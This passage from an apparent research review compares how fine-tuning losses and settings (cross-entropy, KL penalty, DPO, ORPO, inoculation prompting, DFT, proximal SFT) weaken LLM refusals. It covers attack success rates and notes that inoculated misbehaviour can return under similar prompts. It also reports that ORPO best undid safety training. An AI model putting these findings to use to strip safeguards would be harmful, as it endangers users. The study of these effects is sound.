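For Llama on Alpaca, this is a change from 1 of the 330 requests to 53. Disagreement between judges is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The rates may understate how far refusals weakened, because the team tested only the most likely reply to each request and did not count a score of 4 as harmful. Both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with the rest, whichever harmless dataset they were fine-tuned on.

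The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings: one epoch (a single pass through the data), a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, and a batch size of 128, so each update averages the gradient over 128 examples. The team repeated the Alpaca run at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally harmed safety more, which Qi and colleagues tentatively attribute to larger and less stable updates.

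Smaller batches also mean more updates. One pass through roughly 50,000 examples takes about 390 updates with batches of 128 and about 3,100 with batches of 16, so the small-batch model has many more opportunities to change. But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because training for more epochs did not reliably raise the harmfulness rate. The team suspects that long training makes the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

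### Task-specific data

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly teaches a model to do whatever the user asks, which is close to the opposite of refusing, but fine-tuning on school mathematics doesn't obviously do that. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, a University of Oxford study, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked whether an ordinary user could end up with a harmful model by training on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on seven datasets of true-or-false questions, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and sentence completion. They found that ordinary users were unlikely to get a harmful model by accident when they used each dataset's usual prompt format.

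The starting model was safe, complying with none of the requests in one set of harmful instructions and 19% of those in a set of harmful questions. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, could raise accuracy from 19% to 30%, so the result was not simply a failure to train.

The finding didn't hold for manipulated data. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote the same tasks in a style that encourages general obedience, the fine-tuned models became much more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the data still looked harmless. Since the tasks hadn't changed, the presentation of the data mattered. The paper's printed objective adds up the probabilities of the answers, not their logarithms. This is probably shorthand for cross-entropy, but taken literally it is a different loss, which gives most weight to examples whose answers already have a high probability under the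 model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, dispute the reassuring part of the Oxford result. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with LoRA on seven tasks: two mathematics datasets, sentence completion, commonsense reasoning, medical questions, code and translation. Each run lasted one epoch, at a learning rate of either $2\times10^{-5}$ or $2\times10^{-4}$. They then used a classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the models' replies to three sets of harmful requests.

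At the higher rate, the ASR averaged over the seven tasks was 20.2% for Llama, 19.1% for Qwen and 78.8% for Mistral. Before training, the three models had rates of 12.75%, 9.5% and 65.5% on DirectHarm4, one of the three sets of requests. Subtracting these from the later rates would be misleading, because the later rates average all three sets. In the team's own matched comparisons, raising the learning rate tenfold made ASR rise substantially more for all three models on most tasks, and Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

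The higher learning rate also gave better accuracy on most tasks. A company that tunes the learning rate only for accuracy would therefore tend to pick the more damaging setting unintentionally, without changing the loss function.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed the danger because it used models with strong initial safety and cautious learning rates. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The two studies share three datasets but no model, and they use different harmful requests and judges. They may also apply different standards for what makes a model harmful. After training, Llama3 had an ASR between 14% and 31% depending on the task, so it still refused most requests, while Mistral complied with about two thirds of DirectHarm4 before any fine-tuning. The Oxford conclusion may well hold for a firmly aligned model at a low learning rate, but we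 can't safely extend it to any chat model at whatever rate works best.

*DataRx* also includes an experiment with added safety data that is informative about the tutoring company's problem. The team added one safety example for every hundred task examples, or about 72 for the 7,168 problems in GSM8K. Each safety example pairs a harmful request with a supposedly safe answer. The table gives the results for Llama3 with safety examples drawn at random from two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails.

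| Training data | Accuracy on GSM8K | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 66.19% | 30.96% |
| GSM8K and Aegis | 66.19% | 5.37% |
| GSM8K and BeaverTails | 65.81% | 67.68% |

These three models have nearly the same mathematics scores. BeaverTails is a safety collection, but some of its answers do not refuse, and the team blames such noisy examples for the damage. Qi and colleagues got better results with a different safety collection. Adding 250 to 1,000 of its examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. In terms of Chen and colleagues' bound, BeaverTails may be a poor substitute for the original safety data. In the *DataRx* tests on GSM8K, low ASR generally came with more over-refusal.

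### Learning rate and optimiser settings as a rival explanation

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported damage to safety comes from poor optimisation choices rather than an unavoidable conflict between usefulness and safety. In their main experiments, they fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with ordinary cross-entropy, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch.

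With better settings, the ASR fell from 15.96% to 4.62%. These rates correspond to 83 and 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a commonly used list of harmful requests. To address the possibility that gentler settings preserve refusals only because the model learns less, Kim and colleagues trained the gentler runs for more epochs. They report similar scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

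This may also explain why *DataRx* found a trade-off between safety and accuracy that Kim and colleagues did not. The *DataRx* runs lasted one epoch at both learning rates, so the low-rate runs got no extra training to raise their accuracy. Nobody has checked whether more epochs at the low rate would have closed the accuracy gap on those seven tasks while keeping the models safer.

The effect of training length seems to depend on the learning rate. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the ASR on Dolly stayed high regardless of the number of epochs. With a lower rate and longer training, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, at similar or slightly better utility. Kim and colleagues explain this by proposing a safety basin, a region around the original parameters within which the model keeps its refusals. In their account, small steps let the model settle on a solution inside the basin, whereas large or noisy steps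 carry it out early and more training doesn't bring it back. This explanation is consistent with the theory that damage grows with distance from the aligned model, though that theory doesn't predict that ASR would fall during further training.

The same paper then gives a reason not to blame the settings alone. Models fine-tuned on different harmless datasets ended in very different places:

| Dataset | Examples | MT-Bench score (1–10) | ASR |
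|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 3.88 | 15.96% |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Orca | 15,000 | 4.83 | 0% |
| Orca | 50,000 | 5.04 | 0.19% |

Fine-tuning on Orca gave about the same utility as fine-tuning on Alpaca, with almost no harm. Kim and colleagues found that Orca resembles safety data more than the other datasets do, but its similarity score was only 0.013 out of 1, which they consider too low to explain the low harm. The datasets also differ in who wrote the answers, and the table doesn't show whether that, the subject matter or the style accounts for the difference in harm.

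Their proposed remedy leaves the loss alone as well. During training, the developer keeps a second copy of the model whose parameters are a running average:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t}=\eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters after $t$ ordinary updates, and $\eta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. The average starts at the original parameters and moves away from them slowly. With $\eta=0.999$, the original parameters still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 updates. The averaged copy had an ASR of about 3% without any safety data. Every gradient is still computed from the cross-entropy loss, so the improvement comes from keeping the final parameters closer to the original ones.

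The headline rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases. Fine-tuning on Dolly can change a model's wording, so some of the original 16% may be harmless replies that lack those phrases. The direction of the effect is better supported, since Qi and colleagues and *DataRx* both used other judges and found more harm at higher learning rates, and Piskorz and colleagues found more forgetting of general abilities.

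### Dependence on the epoch, the judge and the benchmark

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who choose fine-tuning settings arbitrarily can get almost any safety result, and that the safest settings are of little use if the model can't do the task. They propose choosing settings by task accuracy, as a real developer would, and then measuring the resulting model's safety.

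They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on Alpaca and four datasets with checkable answers: GSM8K, two sets of science questions (Science10k and ARC), and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. They used four LoRA configurations, varying the size of the added matrices and the layers that received them, and saved the model after each of five epochs, which produced 400 versions in total. Each version answered 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful, for the most accurate version of each model on each checkable task.

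| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Harmfulness rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in 5. Eight of the rises were smaller than three points, small enough that a different judge might reverse the result. Qwen-3-4B, the least safe model at the start, became much safer on three of the four tasks. Mistral, the least safe model in *DataRx*, did not improve in this way, so weak initial safety does not determine whether harmfulness rises or falls.

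The two alarming numbers in the ARC column are probably inflated by mislabelled replies. ARC's training answers are single letters, and models trained on them sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, when the models had in fact lost the ability to write a normal answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking coherence by reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Unusually high perplexity is a sign that the replies may be nonsense.

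Harmfulness also changed over the course of training. It generally rose during the first two epochs and fell later, while task accuracy kept rising. Qi and colleagues and *DataRx* both measured after one epoch by default, which may be when harmfulness is close to its peak. Why it later falls is unknown. The model may start refusing again, or it may become less able to write a useful harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues suspected of their longest runs.

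Whether the rate rose or fell could even depend on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K ended well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the team compared Llama Guard's harmfulness rate with a second classifier's compliance rate. In the smallest Llama model, harmfulness often fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. Both classifiers could be right, because a reply can comply with a request in a harmless way.

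These results don't overturn the 2023 finding. The 2023 increase, from 1 harmful reply to 53, is far larger than most of the changes in this table, and it came from different models, data and training methods. But these results make it hard to defend a general statement such as "harmless fine-tuning reduces safety" without naming the model, the task and the length of training.

### The form of the original safety training

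The results of a before-and-after study also depend on how the developer trained the model earlier. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest that refusals disappear easily because models learn them as stock phrases. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to a sample of harmful requests began with the same five words, while the most common opening for harmless requests appeared in about 1% of replies.

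To test this, they did the safety training themselves, fine-tuning three base models without prior chat or safety training on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests each. The harmful requests were paired with one of three kinds of safe answer: a fixed refusal drawn from a list, the normal answer of an existing chat model, or an answer that explains why the request is harmful and redirects the user. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 more harmless instructions and counted the replies to AdvBench that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harm. The rates below are averages over three random seeds.

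| Model | Safe answers in training | Harmful rate before later tuning | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| | Chat model's | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 |
| | Explained | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| | Chat model's | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 |
| | Explained | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
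| | Chat model's | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 |
| | Explained | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

Models trained on explained answers ended with the lowest compliance rate in all three families. They also began with the lowest rate, so it is less clear whether their safety was more durable. Explained answers gave the smallest rise only on Llama, and they gave the largest on Qwen. Comparing rises is also imperfect, because a model that already complies with half of the requests has less room to get worse. Huang and colleagues' comparison of varied and uniform safe answers is better evidence on durability, because their models began at the same safety rate.

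The size of the benefit also depends on what counts as harm. In extra tests on Llama, the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as unsafe was 44.6% with fixed refusals and 35.6% with explained answers. The share containing specific, usable harmful detail fell only from 23.5% to 20.8%. The model with explained answers also kept more of its refusals after further training on GSM8K, so its advantage was not limited to later training on general instructions.

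A small test in the same paper shows how much the training text can affect the cross-entropy gradient. The team computed the gradient for the output layer alone, using one model and four harmful prompts. Its norm was 58.6 when the target was a fixed refusal, 54.4 when it was an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.3 when the targets were explained answers written for each prompt. The loss, parameters and prompts were the same throughout, so the eightfold difference came from the target text. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate the effects of an answer's length, its relevance to the prompt and its probability under the original model. The explained answers averaged 117 words, far more than a stock apology.

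Later cross-entropy tuning also undid much of the safety training done with DPO. One Mistral model's compliance rate rose from 0.06% to 75.4%. When the preference pairs were chosen to favour natural, helpful safe answers, the rate rose from 0.19% to 71.3%. These figures don't show whether DPO gives more or less durable safety than SFT, because the DPO experiments began from different models and used different safety data.

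The questions in the safety data may matter as much as the answers. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compares models trained from a base version of Llama-2 on safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data used in later fine-tuning. Across fine-tuning tasks, some of them openly harmful, ASR ended up to 10.33 points higher in the models trained on similar safety data. The paper's explanation is that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples are easier to overwrite when later training covers the same range.

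This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' observation that Orca, the harmless dataset most similar to safety data, did the least damage. But their comparison used three ready-made datasets that differ in many ways, and it measured similarity to a public safety collection, not the one Meta used for Llama. Selecting the safety data and keeping the later task fixed is the stronger test, although it barely helps explain why Orca did the least damage.

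### Why the harm cannot be assigned to cross-entropy

In all these experiments, the fine-tuning whose effects the researchers measured used cross-entropy. Write $r$ for the rest of the recipe, $\text{ASR}_0$ for the rate before fine-tuning, and $\ell$ for some other loss. A before-and-after study estimates

$$\text{ASR}(\text{cross-entropy},r)-\text{ASR}_0,$$

while the effect of choosing cross-entropy over the alternative is

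$$\text{ASR}(\text{cross-entropy},r)-\text{ASR}(\ell,r).$$

The second expression needs a training run with $\ell$, and none of these studies includes one. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama's harmfulness rate by 15.8 points. We can't tell from the published numbers how much forward KL would have raised the rate on the same prompts and at the same settings. If it had also added 15.8 points, the choice of loss would have made no difference, whereas if it had added nothing, changing the loss would have prevented the whole increase.

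The small changes in the Canadian study don't show that cross-entropy had no effect on safety either, because another loss might have made those models safer or less safe on the same tasks.

Isolating the effect of the loss requires a run with another loss, but that is not enough, because cross-entropy can have larger gradients than forward KL. If both runs use the same learning rate, forward KL on soft targets might look safer even though cross-entropy would have been just as safe at a lower rate. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, remove only part of this difference.

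Differences in data can distort such a comparison at least as much. In *DataRx*, Llama's attack success rate on the mathematics task ranged from 5% to 68% when about 1% of the examples were changed, while accuracy stayed almost constant. DPO and ORPO require a much larger change to the data because they need rejected answers.

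## Matched comparisons of fine-tuning objectives on the same tasks

*Objective Matters* includes runs with other losses, which before-and-after studies lack. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned the same models with six methods and measured both task performance and ASR. They conclude that the choice of method hardly affects safety in short training runs but becomes a main factor in longer ones. Their published averages give little support to that conclusion. Only two of the comparisons change the loss without also changing the data or the prompts.

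### Six methods, four tasks

The training data covered school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions (SuperGPQA), legal reasoning, and cybersecurity advice. Mathematics and engineering have checkable answers, but for the other two tasks a Qwen3 model scored each reply from 1 to 100 against a reference answer. Most of the reported numbers are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the mathematics comparison was repeated on two Gemma2 models and two Qwen models. Every run used LoRA adapters of the same size, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batches of two examples.

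Each run stopped after a fixed number of training tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. If a mathematics problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, the smallest budget covers about 125 problems in about 60 updates, and the largest covers about 4,000 problems in 2,000 updates. By that estimate, the longest runs were shorter than the single pass through 7,168 GSM8K problems in *DataRx*.

The team measured safety with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, both unmodified and with five simple jailbreaks, including role-play and translation. The same classifier judged every reply.

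| Method | Loss | Other changes from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Cross-entropy | None |
| KL penalty | Cross-entropy plus a KL term with weight 0.001 | None |
| Inoculation prompting | Cross-entropy | About half of the training prompts also ask for bad behaviour |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | A control token in training and test prompts |
| DPO | Preference loss | Unsafe answers as rejected examples |
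| ORPO | Cross-entropy plus a preference term with weight 0.05 | Unsafe answers as rejected examples |

Conditional fine-tuning puts a token such as "safe" or "unsafe" in front of the prompt, both in training and at test time, so that the model ties its behaviour to the token. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt to produce a fault, such as a logical fallacy. This is meant to make the model show the fault only when instructed to.

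### Does safety diverge as training gets longer?

At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, Vennemeyer and colleagues found similar ASRs for all six methods, and the results varied more between models than between methods. By 400,000 tokens, the results had begun to group by method. The team reports that ASR rose most steeply with SFT and DPO, and that at large budgets it was lowest with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama had 73.5% accuracy and 9.3% ASR with inoculation prompting, compared with 60.0% and 8.7% with ORPO. If the tutoring company chose ORPO over inoculation prompting, it would prevent about 6 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts but lose 135 correct answers per 1,000 problems.

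The paper shows most other single-budget results only in graphs, but it prints each method's ASR averaged over all budgets and attacks. These are the percentages for Llama, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
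| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On GSM8K, SFT has the second-lowest average rate, but its average would be among the highest if all six methods had started equally safe and SFT had then become the least safe. The paper also describes SFT and DPO as consistently more vulnerable, particularly on tasks with checkable answers, yet only ORPO did better than these two on GSM8K. The choice of attack may explain part of the mismatch, because the graph that introduces the divergence covers a single jailbreak while the table averages all of them. But the paper makes the same claim about a second graph, which does average over the jailbreaks.

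The results at 800,000 tokens are also hard to reconcile with the table. ORPO's ASR of 8.7% is higher than its average of 6.8%. If both figures cover the same attacks, and the average covers six budgets, then ORPO's ASR averaged about 6.4% at the other five. It would therefore have ended training above that level, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe ORPO as halting or even reversing the growth in vulnerability. Inoculation prompting would have ended slightly below its own average.

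Few of the differences in the table are statistically clear. If two averages have independent errors and intervals of $\pm a$ and $\pm b$, the interval for their difference is $\pm\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. On GSM8K, the KL penalty's ASR is $3.0\pm2.0$ points above SFT's, and ORPO's is $1.7\pm1.6$ points below SFT's. ORPO's advantage would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for five comparisons with SFT. On the other three datasets, no method differs from SFT by more than 1.2 points, and the intervals for those differences are about ±2.5.

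These calculations are approximate. All the methods were tested on the same requests, so the comparisons are probably somewhat more precise than the formula implies. If the published intervals leave out the variation between repeated training runs, the true uncertainty is larger. The table has no row for Llama before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether any method, including SFT, weakened refusals. It also covers only one safety benchmark, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark can reverse a result.

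A late divergence could still be real, because averaging over budgets dilutes an effect that appears only in the longest runs. Testing this would require each method's ASR and accuracy at every budget, from several training runs.

### Comparisons that change only the loss

The KL penalty is the cleanest test in the study, but its weight was only 0.001. In the three-token example from the theory section, if training has raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.6 to 0.9, with "Sorry" now at 0.02 and "The" at 0.08, cross-entropy still pushes "Sure" upwards with a gradient of −0.1. The gradient of the KL term is 0.161, which the weight reduces to 0.00016, about 600 times weaker than the cross-entropy gradient it is meant to counteract.

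Even a much heavier KL penalty may have little effect. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models on long mathematics solutions with a KL penalty weight of 0.5. Average scores on mathematics and on other subjects were within 2.3 points of those with plain SFT.

The KL runs in *Objective Matters* should therefore have behaved almost like SFT, unless the code scales the two terms differently from the printed formula. This holds even if the code contains the formula's sign error, because a reward for drift with a weight of 0.001 is just as weak as a penalty. Yet the KL runs did 3.0 points worse than SFT on GSM8K, the clearest difference from SFT in the table. Chance variation between training runs is a likely explanation. If so, ORPO's smaller advantage over SFT could also be due to chance. These results are not evidence against stronger or adaptive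 penalties, such as the adaptive regularisation in *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026).

DPO and ORPO provide the other clean comparison, because both use the same pairs of safe and unsafe answers. On GSM8K, ORPO's average ASR is $2.3\pm1.6$ points lower. On the other three tasks, the two are within 0.6 points of each other, and DPO has the lower rate on SuperGPQA. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that ORPO's cross-entropy term, which DPO lacks, anchors the model. That would do little to explain the similar results on those three tasks.

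Comparing ORPO with SFT mixes the effect of the loss with that of the extra data. Write $\Delta=\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ for how strongly the model favours the preferred answer. The gradient of the ORPO loss as the paper prints it is

$$\nabla L=-(1+w)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)+w\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x),\qquad w=0.05\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Since $w$ is always below 0.05, the first term is ordinary SFT with at most 5% added weight. The second term pushes the model away from the unsafe answer. So if ORPO is safer than SFT, the unsafe examples are the more likely reason. A fairer test would give SFT some safety data too, since a small amount of the right kind sharply cut ASR in *DataRx*.

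ORPO's formula does not inherently favour safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared methods for deliberately undoing safety training and found that ORPO was the most effective.

ORPO's low accuracy also suggests that the model may have kept its refusals simply because training changed it less. Accuracy was still 60.0% against 73.5% at the largest budget, although Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that the preference term slows learning at small budgets and that ORPO recovers at large ones. The way the budget is counted may partly explain the gap. If it includes the tokens of both answers in a pair, ORPO saw fewer worked solutions than SFT at the same budget. A useful check would compare the ORPO model with an earlier SFT version that also solves 60% of the problems. It should include a test of over-refusal, which the study did not measure, because training against unsafe answers could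 make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning

Inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning use the same cross-entropy loss as SFT, so any difference between either method and SFT is an effect of the prompts. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no new answers and its accuracy stays close to that of SFT. Its average ASR is higher than SFT's on GSM8K and SuperGPQA and lower on the legal and cybersecurity tasks, but every difference is within the margin of error. Conditional fine-tuning gives similarly mixed results, with the lowest ASR on SuperGPQA, by a tenth of a point, and the same ASR as SFT on the legal task.

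Researchers developed inoculation prompting for training data that contains the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the tutor in a set of training dialogues flatters the student, and every prompt includes a request for flattery, the model learns to flatter on request more than as a general habit. GSM8K's solutions contain no such fault, so if the method works there, it must work differently. The paper's description suggests that the altered prompts contained a request for a fault while the answers stayed correct. That would train the model to ignore requests to misbehave, and the habit might carry over to harmful requests. Vennemeyer and colleagues propose a related explanation, that the altered prompts keep the model from learning to answer everything.

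*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, reports two limits that matter for using it as a default. The developer has to know the bad behaviour in advance to write the instruction, and in two of the paper's settings, preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with more training steps. *Objective Matters* makes its strongest claims for the method at the largest training budgets, which conflicts with the second limit, although the two papers concern different behaviours and data.

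In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in prompt wording matter. They trained on data that makes a model misbehave well beyond the training task. Telling the model during training that it was "malicious" brought this misbehaviour close to zero afterwards, but telling it that it was "evil" had much less effect.

A suppressed behaviour can also return. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dubiński et al., 2026) found that inoculated models could pass standard tests and still misbehave on harmless prompts that resembled the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a variant of inoculation that ties bad behaviour to an invented word. Even prompts that negated the instruction often brought the behaviour back, though the effect's strength varied widely between runs.

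In experiments on Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tended to revive the behaviour more strongly when the model's internal state was closer to its state during training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours. A fixed set of five jailbreaks would miss this weakness unless one of them happened to put the model into a similar state.

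### Changes in personality scores

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether mathematics training changes a model's answers to personality questions. The questions covered narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), together known as the Dark Triad. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that fits the trait.

Up to medium token budgets, most changes were within the margin of error. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the scores rose clearly with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, and most with SFT. With ORPO and the KL penalty, they stayed statistically indistinguishable from the original model's. The legal data produced less drift than GSM8K. Most results on toxicity, truthfulness, gender bias and emotional understanding hardly changed.

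The methods differ more clearly here than on ASR, but the same doubts about the cause apply. ORPO had the unsafe answers to learn from and learned less mathematics. The KL penalty seems too weak to have prevented a drift that SFT produced. Finding a significant change under SFT but not under the penalty also doesn't show that the two differ, which would need a direct test.

Inoculation prompting produced personality scores close to those of SFT, whatever its effect on refusals. The paper's later discussion lists it among the methods that reduce drift, which contradicts the results. Personality scores and ASR measure different things, so a company worried about dangerous requests can't use personality scores in place of ASR.

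### Newer losses that aim for accuracy

A separate line of research replaces cross-entropy for the sake of better task performance. Much of it starts from the observation that cross-entropy pushes hardest on tokens the model thought unlikely, which may be noise or an unusual turn of phrase. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's own probability $p$ for it:

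$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\operatorname{sg}(p)\log p.$$

The function $\operatorname{sg}$ tells the optimiser to treat that factor as a constant. The gradient is then the cross-entropy gradient times $p$. Minimising $-p$ directly gives the same gradient, because the derivative of $-p$ equals $-p$ times the derivative of $\log p$. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, accordingly call the two essentially equivalent. They place both $-p$ and cross-entropy in one family of losses,

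$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which becomes cross-entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and matches $-p$ at $\alpha=1$. The push on the correct token has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$.

| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | $-p$ or DFT | $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

The first row matters most for safety because a firmly aligned model gives a low probability to a compliant opening after a harmful request. If a few harmful examples slipped into the training data, cross-entropy would push hard towards compliance, while $-p$ would push about a hundredth as hard. The drawback, as with reverse KL, is that lost refusals would be slow to return. On harmless data, the smaller updates might keep the model closer to its starting point. These are predictions from the formula, and no published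 study appears to have tested refusals after training with DFT or $-p$.

Researchers have measured only accuracy, and the better loss depends on the task. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, it averaged 36.5% with $-p$ and 22.7% with cross-entropy. The two losses gave similar results on medical questions. On puzzles made of text drawings, which were probably absent from the models' earlier training data, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after cross-entropy training and none after training with $-p$. The main experiments used base models without prior safety training, so even a test with harmful requests would have shown little about whether $-p$ preserves refusals. Testing that would require starting from a chat model.

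Zhu and colleagues did start from chat models. Their loss, proximal SFT, limits how fast a token's probability can rise. With $r=p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ for the ratio between the current model and a recent copy of it, training maximises

$$\min(r,\,1+\varepsilon).$$

With their setting of $\varepsilon=0.28$, a token whose probability starts at 0.5 gets no further push once it reaches 0.64, until the copy is next refreshed. The table gives average scores on mathematics and on seven other benchmarks, and also lists one of the seven, the instruction-following test IFEval, separately. The team picked each trained version by its mathematics results.

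| Model | Training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| | SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| | SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| | Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| | SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| | SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| | Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

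This is the kind of comparison the tutoring company needs, but it didn't include a safety test. Two Llama models that scored within a point of each other on mathematics differed by 36 points on following instructions. Shorter training can't explain the gap, at least for Qwen, where the proximal version had 1,300 updates and the SFT version had 700. The choice of loss can clearly change the side effects of fine-tuning even when utility is nearly equal.

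It is hard to predict whether the same holds for refusals. A model that follows instructions badly may also follow harmful ones badly, so SFT could have the lower ASR. The "human alignment" experiments by Zhu and colleagues measure only the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

Proximal SFT also doesn't guarantee that the model stays near the aligned model, because the copy changes during training. When the team froze the copy at the original Qwen model, the IFEval score rose to 76.5, slightly above its starting value. But the score on one set of competition problems was 13.0, compared with 19.4 for normal Proximal SFT and 22.1 for SFT.

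DFT is meant to have some of the advantages of reinforcement learning. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), reinforcement learning left harmfulness almost unchanged, while SFT raised it. The reinforcement learning result may not carry over to DFT, because DFT still trains on fixed answers. Follow-up work such as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyses why DFT improves task performance and where it falls short, and *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) compares DFT with SFT and other variants on mathematics and general tasks.

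*Towards On-Policy SFT* also rejects using the same learning rate for all losses, because the newer losses reduce each token's weight without compensating. In a safety test at a shared rate, DFT could preserve more refusals simply because it makes smaller updates to the model.

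## Experiments that change who writes the training text

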